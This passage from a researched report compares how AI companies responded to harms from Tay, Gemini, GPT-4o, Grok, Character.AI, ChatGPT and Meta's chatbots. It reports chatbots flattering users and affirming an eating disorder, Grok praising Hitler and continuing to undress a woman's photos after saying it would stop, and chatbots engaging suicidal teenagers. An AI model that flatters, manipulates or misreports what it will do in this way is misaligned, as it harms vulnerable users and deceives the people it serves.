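| Anthropic | Decide general shareholder votes | A majority of the seven founders | None known since the listing | How the founders vote among themselves |
| Anthropic | Overrule the trust | Founders with employees, by Mowshowitz's reading | None known | Whether anyone has threatened to use it |

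## How AI developers have responded to harms from their products

Outsiders rarely learn that an AI developer held back a model, so the public record mostly covers models already in use. It shows how long developers took to fix a fault after release, and sometimes who had warned them before release.

Some faults produce output that thousands of people can see and copy, so the company hears about them within hours. Others develop in private conversations over weeks or months and may hurt only a small share of users, such as children or people in a mental health crisis. The comparison below groups cases by who could see the harm, because grouping them by reaction speed would make it true by definition that companies fix visible failures quickly.

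### Tay, Gemini and the flattering GPT-4o

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. In February 2024, people on X circulated pictures of Black and Asian Nazi soldiers made with Google's Gemini, which Google had tuned to show a range of people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, about two days after the criticism spread, and did not restore the feature until August. Only Google has controlling founders, but the two companies reacted at about the same speed.

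The best-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations and got lines celebrating hunger. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

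OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff monitored the update after the rollout finished on 25 April and could see by Sunday 27 April that it was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was therefore complete about two days after OpenAI recognized the problem and five days after the rollout began.

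Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results of its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on users' emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch checks. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model toward the ones that score well. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped weaken the main score that had been limiting flattery.

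OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over concerns about model behavior, even when the metrics looked good. Nothing in its account suggests that the board or a safety committee took part in the launch or the withdrawal. The company withdrew an update that users in the trial had liked, which counts in its favor, though it lost little by returning to a version that was already popular.

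### Grok's antisemitic posts

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the software that feeds posts on X to Grok. The change reactivated old instructions, and the next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, and the change was live for 16 hours before they disabled the chatbot. They therefore disabled it at about 3 p.m., between three and 15 hours after noticing, if "morning" means midnight to noon.

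Users and journalists had already condemned the posts, but governments mostly acted later. Maginative mentions a complaint to the European Commission over insults to Polish politicians, and a partial block on Grok in Turkey after it insulted the country's president. Musk released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July.

This repair was xAI's third in five months. In February, users found that someone had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying the company reversed this as soon as people pointed it out. In May, Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. xAI blamed an unauthorized change and promised round-the-clock monitoring. Each repair was quick, but none prevented the next failure, so response time doesn't measure how well a company prevents further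 failures.

Devin Kim, a former xAI employee, alleges that the company had some warning. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers, describes a project to study Grok's racial and political bias, which he began in June 2025 with xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks. Kim says he told Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and his supervisor, that the model was biased. He attributes the July posts to clumsy instructions meant to correct that bias, whereas xAI blamed faulty code. The warning he describes was about bias in general, so it does not show that anyone foresaw that Grok would praise Hitler.

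In the complaint, Kim blames Ba rather than Musk. He says Ba called AI safety "useless", while Musk expected proper testing and intervened when Ba tried to avoid tests that European rules required. Kim briefed Musk on his findings on 12 September. Ba fired him three days later, and Musk did not answer his request to be reinstated. If this account is accurate, the warning reached the controlling owner, but the employee who gave it had no protection.

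Other former employees blame Musk himself. According to The Decoder, two told The Verge that xAI neglected safety, and one said Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. Kim is suing companies Musk controls, so he had no obvious reason to flatter Musk, though presenting the firing as one executive's retaliation may help his case. Both accounts could be partly right, since an owner can want legally required testing and still dislike limits on what a chatbot produces.

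### Sexualized images made with Grok

In late December 2025 xAI added a button to X that let users alter photos with Grok, and many used it to undress real women and children. Staff had known of the demand for months. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, quotes a worker on the image generator who, from spring 2025, often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied with 90% of them. In June 2025 a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

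Workers who labeled Grok's training data also came across explicit material involving minors, some of which Grok had generated. Managers told them to flag it and keep it out of future training, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW*. This instruction covered only training data and did not protect the people whom users would later target.

Outside researchers measured the harm within days. Computer Weekly reports that AI Forensics, a European research group, examined Grok's output from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire", four-fifths of them women. According to a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI, Grok posted 4.4 million images to X in nine days, and The New York Times estimated that at least 41% of them were sexualized. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group,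 estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days to 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. At that average rate, each extra day added about 270,000 sexualized images.

The company imposed its first restriction on 9 January, limiting image tools on X to paying users. The separate Grok app stayed open to everyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia then announced temporary bans, and Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, the day California announced its own investigation, X said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing where that was illegal (Associated Press, *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter photos the following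 afternoon, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the app.

The first limit came about two weeks after the button and seven months after the widely viewed post in June. Musk said he knew of no naked underage images made by Grok, and that if someone tricked it into doing something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". The writer Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of his children, says Grok kept making images of her after telling her it would stop (PBS). Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior had announced their departures in early December. A source told CNN that Musk had resisted guardrails for Grok.

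The scandal did not hurt Grok's popularity, so pressure had to come from governments. Average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. Musk had been promoting "user active seconds", a measure of the time people spend talking to the chatbot.

That pressure has been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports no finding as of 14 October 2026. Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content after X immediately repaired a separate gap in its age checks for pornography. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November, alleging that they left out safeguards standard in the industry and misled the public about the January fixes. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes the company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, as saying it acted promptly when "bad actors" misused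 the tool. A European Union ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) asks whether Europe needed that new rule or only to enforce the ones it had.

### Character.AI and teenagers

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters and celebrities. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to GZERO Media, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, alleging that he had repeatedly signaled that he was suicidal and that the chatbot never stepped out of its role or offered a crisis line.

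The date Character.AI learned of his death is not public. The company said in October that it had added protections over the previous six months, including a pop-up showing a suicide hotline, so the pop-up may have come before the lawsuit. Other features clearly coincided with the lawsuit. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reports that the company linked to a list of them in its message of condolence.

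Later changes followed the same pattern. After journalists found chatbots with suicide and pedophilia themes, Character.AI issued its second safety update in under a month (Dupré, *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots*). A second lawsuit followed in December 2024, over conversations that included a hint that it might be acceptable for a child to kill his parents. The company then announced a separate model for teenagers, which it said it had built in the past month (Axios, *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*, 2024).

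On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, with a two-hour daily limit until then. It cited news reports, regulators' questions, and feedback from safety experts and parents as reasons. The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The November deadline fell 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother filed a lawsuit, which Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)).

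Founder control can't explain the timing, since both founders left for Google in August 2024 and other executives made the later decisions. A hired chief executive gave up about two million users, more than most founders in this history have been willing to lose. By then, though, the company faced several lawsuits and proposals in Congress to ban such products for minors.

### ChatGPT and Meta's chatbots

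In March 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness and emotional dependence but did not show which caused which. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April after months of conversations with GPT-4o. He died two weeks before the update that made the model more flattering, so withdrawing that update did not address whatever had gone wrong in his case.

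In early August, after press reports of users developing delusions, OpenAI added reminders to take a break. Raine's parents sued on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, but it has acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It introduced parental controls on 29 September. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to likely minors, and in February it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

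The records reveal more about Meta, whose chatbots include AI characters that users can talk to on Instagram and WhatsApp. In January 2026, Reuters described internal documents that New Mexico had filed in its child-safety case against the company. Safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots by early 2024. Employees wrote that they had pushed for parental controls and that Zuckerberg had decided against them. Meta said the state had chosen documents selectively and that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit conversations away from younger users.

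Meta blocked its chatbots from sexual role-play on minors' accounts in April 2025, after The Wall Street Journal shared the results of the newspaper's tests with the company. In August Reuters revealed that Meta's guidelines had allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta deleted the passage. Within weeks, 44 attorneys general sent letters and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry. Meta restricted the topics its chatbots could discuss with teenagers, then announced parental controls in October. In January 2026, days before the New Mexico trial began, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready.

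### What eight episodes can show

| Episode | Control at the time | Earliest dated knowledge | Action | Response time | Pressure just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay | Conventionally governed | 23–24 March 2016 | Taken offline, 24 March | Under a day | Users and press |
| Google's Gemini pictures | Founder-controlled, jointly | About 20 February 2024 | Paused 22 February | About 2 days | Users and press |
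| OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o | Nonprofit's board | 27 April 2025; testers' doubts earlier | Withdrawn 28–29 April | About 2 days | Users |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Musk | 8 July 2025 | Disabled the same day | 3 to 15 hours | Users and press |
| Grok's sexualized images | Musk | Spring 2025 | Limits on 9 and 14 January 2026 | 7 to 10 months; 2 weeks from the edit button | Worldwide outcry, then national bans and investigations |
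| Character.AI and minors | Private, founders gone from August 2024 | Not public; death in February 2024 | Hotline pop-up by October 2024; teen chat ended November 2025 | Up to 8 months; 21 months | Lawsuits, press, regulators |
| ChatGPT and people in crisis | Nonprofit's board | March 2025, research on reliance | Break reminders in August 2025; parental controls in September | 5 months; 6 months | Press, then the Raines' lawsuit |
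| Meta's chatbots and minors | Founder-controlled | Early 2024, staff objections | Role-play blocked April 2025; characters suspended for teenagers in early 2026 | About 15 months; about 2 years | Press, attorneys general, a trial |

Four of the five visible failures ended within about two days, at companies with four different forms of control. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share that companies fix that quickly is 28% to 99%. The table also groups an embarrassing chatbot with the deaths of children, and some of its starting dates are less reliable than others. Character.AI's is the date of a death, but the company may have learned of that death much later or received similar complaints earlier. Meta's comes from internal messages that a state obtained, which is partly why Meta looks slowest among the private harms.

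How a company is controlled explains little of how quickly it responded in these cases. The three companies in the last rows all made their main changes after journalists, lawyers or officials had publicized the harm, although one is founder-controlled, one answers to a nonprofit and one had lost its founders. Musk's company was the fastest of the eight in one row and among the slowest in another.

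How much a company stood to lose by fixing a problem explains its response better than how visible the problem was. Visibility does not explain everything, because users' requests for Grok to undress people were public from June 2025. Microsoft, Google and xAI gained nothing from chatbots that praised Hitler or drew absurd pictures, whereas sexual images brought Grok new users. OpenAI's update fits this explanation less neatly because users in the trial had preferred it, but complaints outweighed that preference within days.

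Private harms are also harder to diagnose. In April 2025 OpenAI could compare two versions and restore the better one, but no single change caused the problems that the Raines and Garcia describe, and one death is not enough to show that a chatbot was responsible. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If they died by suicide at the world average of about 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be about 72,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no influence. A company could honestly doubt the connection at first, but that doubt does not justify leaving out a crisis line, which is cheap and useful whatever caused the distress.

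### What carries over from social platforms

AI developers have much the same commercial incentive as social networks. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal and Musk's "active seconds" both reward a chatbot for pleasing people or keeping them talking, much as Instagram's engagement rankings reward posts that hold people's attention. But a chatbot can be instructed to hold a user's attention directly, whereas a social network has to find posts that do. The instructions for Ani, a flirtatious Grok companion, included expecting the user's "undivided adoration" and acting extremely jealous.

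Companies also know things about their products that outsiders don't. Like the warnings about Instagram, the staff warnings at xAI and Meta became public through former employees, leaks and lawsuits. They usually came out after the company had changed the product.

Meta comes closest to a direct test, because the same founder faced a similar choice in both social media and chatbots. If New Mexico's documents are representative, Zuckerberg turned down his staff's proposal for parental controls on chatbots about four years after he rejected the ban on cosmetic-surgery filters. This is good evidence that his outlook carried over from one product to the next, but weaker evidence about founders in general, since Character.AI also let teenagers talk to romantic chatbots for years.

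### What does not carry over

A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for everyone in about a day, as OpenAI did. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Removing a chatbot can also harm users. A bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that teenagers cut off from Character.AI too quickly might be at risk of self-harm (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*).

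Even a founder with complete control of a company cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it to run themselves. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer generally can't see what they ask for, as Michigan Public (2026) explains in its report on a lawsuit over abuse images that allegedly involved Stability AI's tools.

People stay on Instagram partly because their friends are there, but chatbot users can switch to a rival without losing touch with friends. An AI developer may therefore lose users faster than a social network would after adding an unpopular safeguard or after a scandal. Developers are also racing to release new models, which makes delays more damaging. xAI launched Grok 4 a day after shutting down its chatbot.

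AI developers have less legal protection than social networks, which have long avoided liability for what their users post, because a chatbot's words and pictures come from the company's own product. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that Grok published its images directly on X, which drew the network into the dispute. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case refused to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that stage and let most of her claims proceed. Regulators' powers still have gaps, however. Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover images that someone generates privately with a chatbot, so Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok app for producing them (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

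Disabling an AI tool can protect other children, but it doesn't undo the harm to those already victimized. A classmate's relative used Grok to turn a girl's eighth-grade graduation photo, taken when she was 14, into abuse material and sent it to others. Her lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say she has no way to remove the images permanently.

Response time is an even poorer measure for the dangers that Kim says he raised with Ba, such as a model that helps someone produce anthrax. Suppose a faulty model creates a 1% chance each day that somebody will use it for an attack. If the company fixes it after five days, there is a 4.9% chance that an attack has already happened. After 50 days, the chance is 39%. Only stopping the release brings the chance to zero. For harms like that, the useful part of the GPT-4o episode is the company's decision to launch when the measurements looked good but testers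 had doubts.
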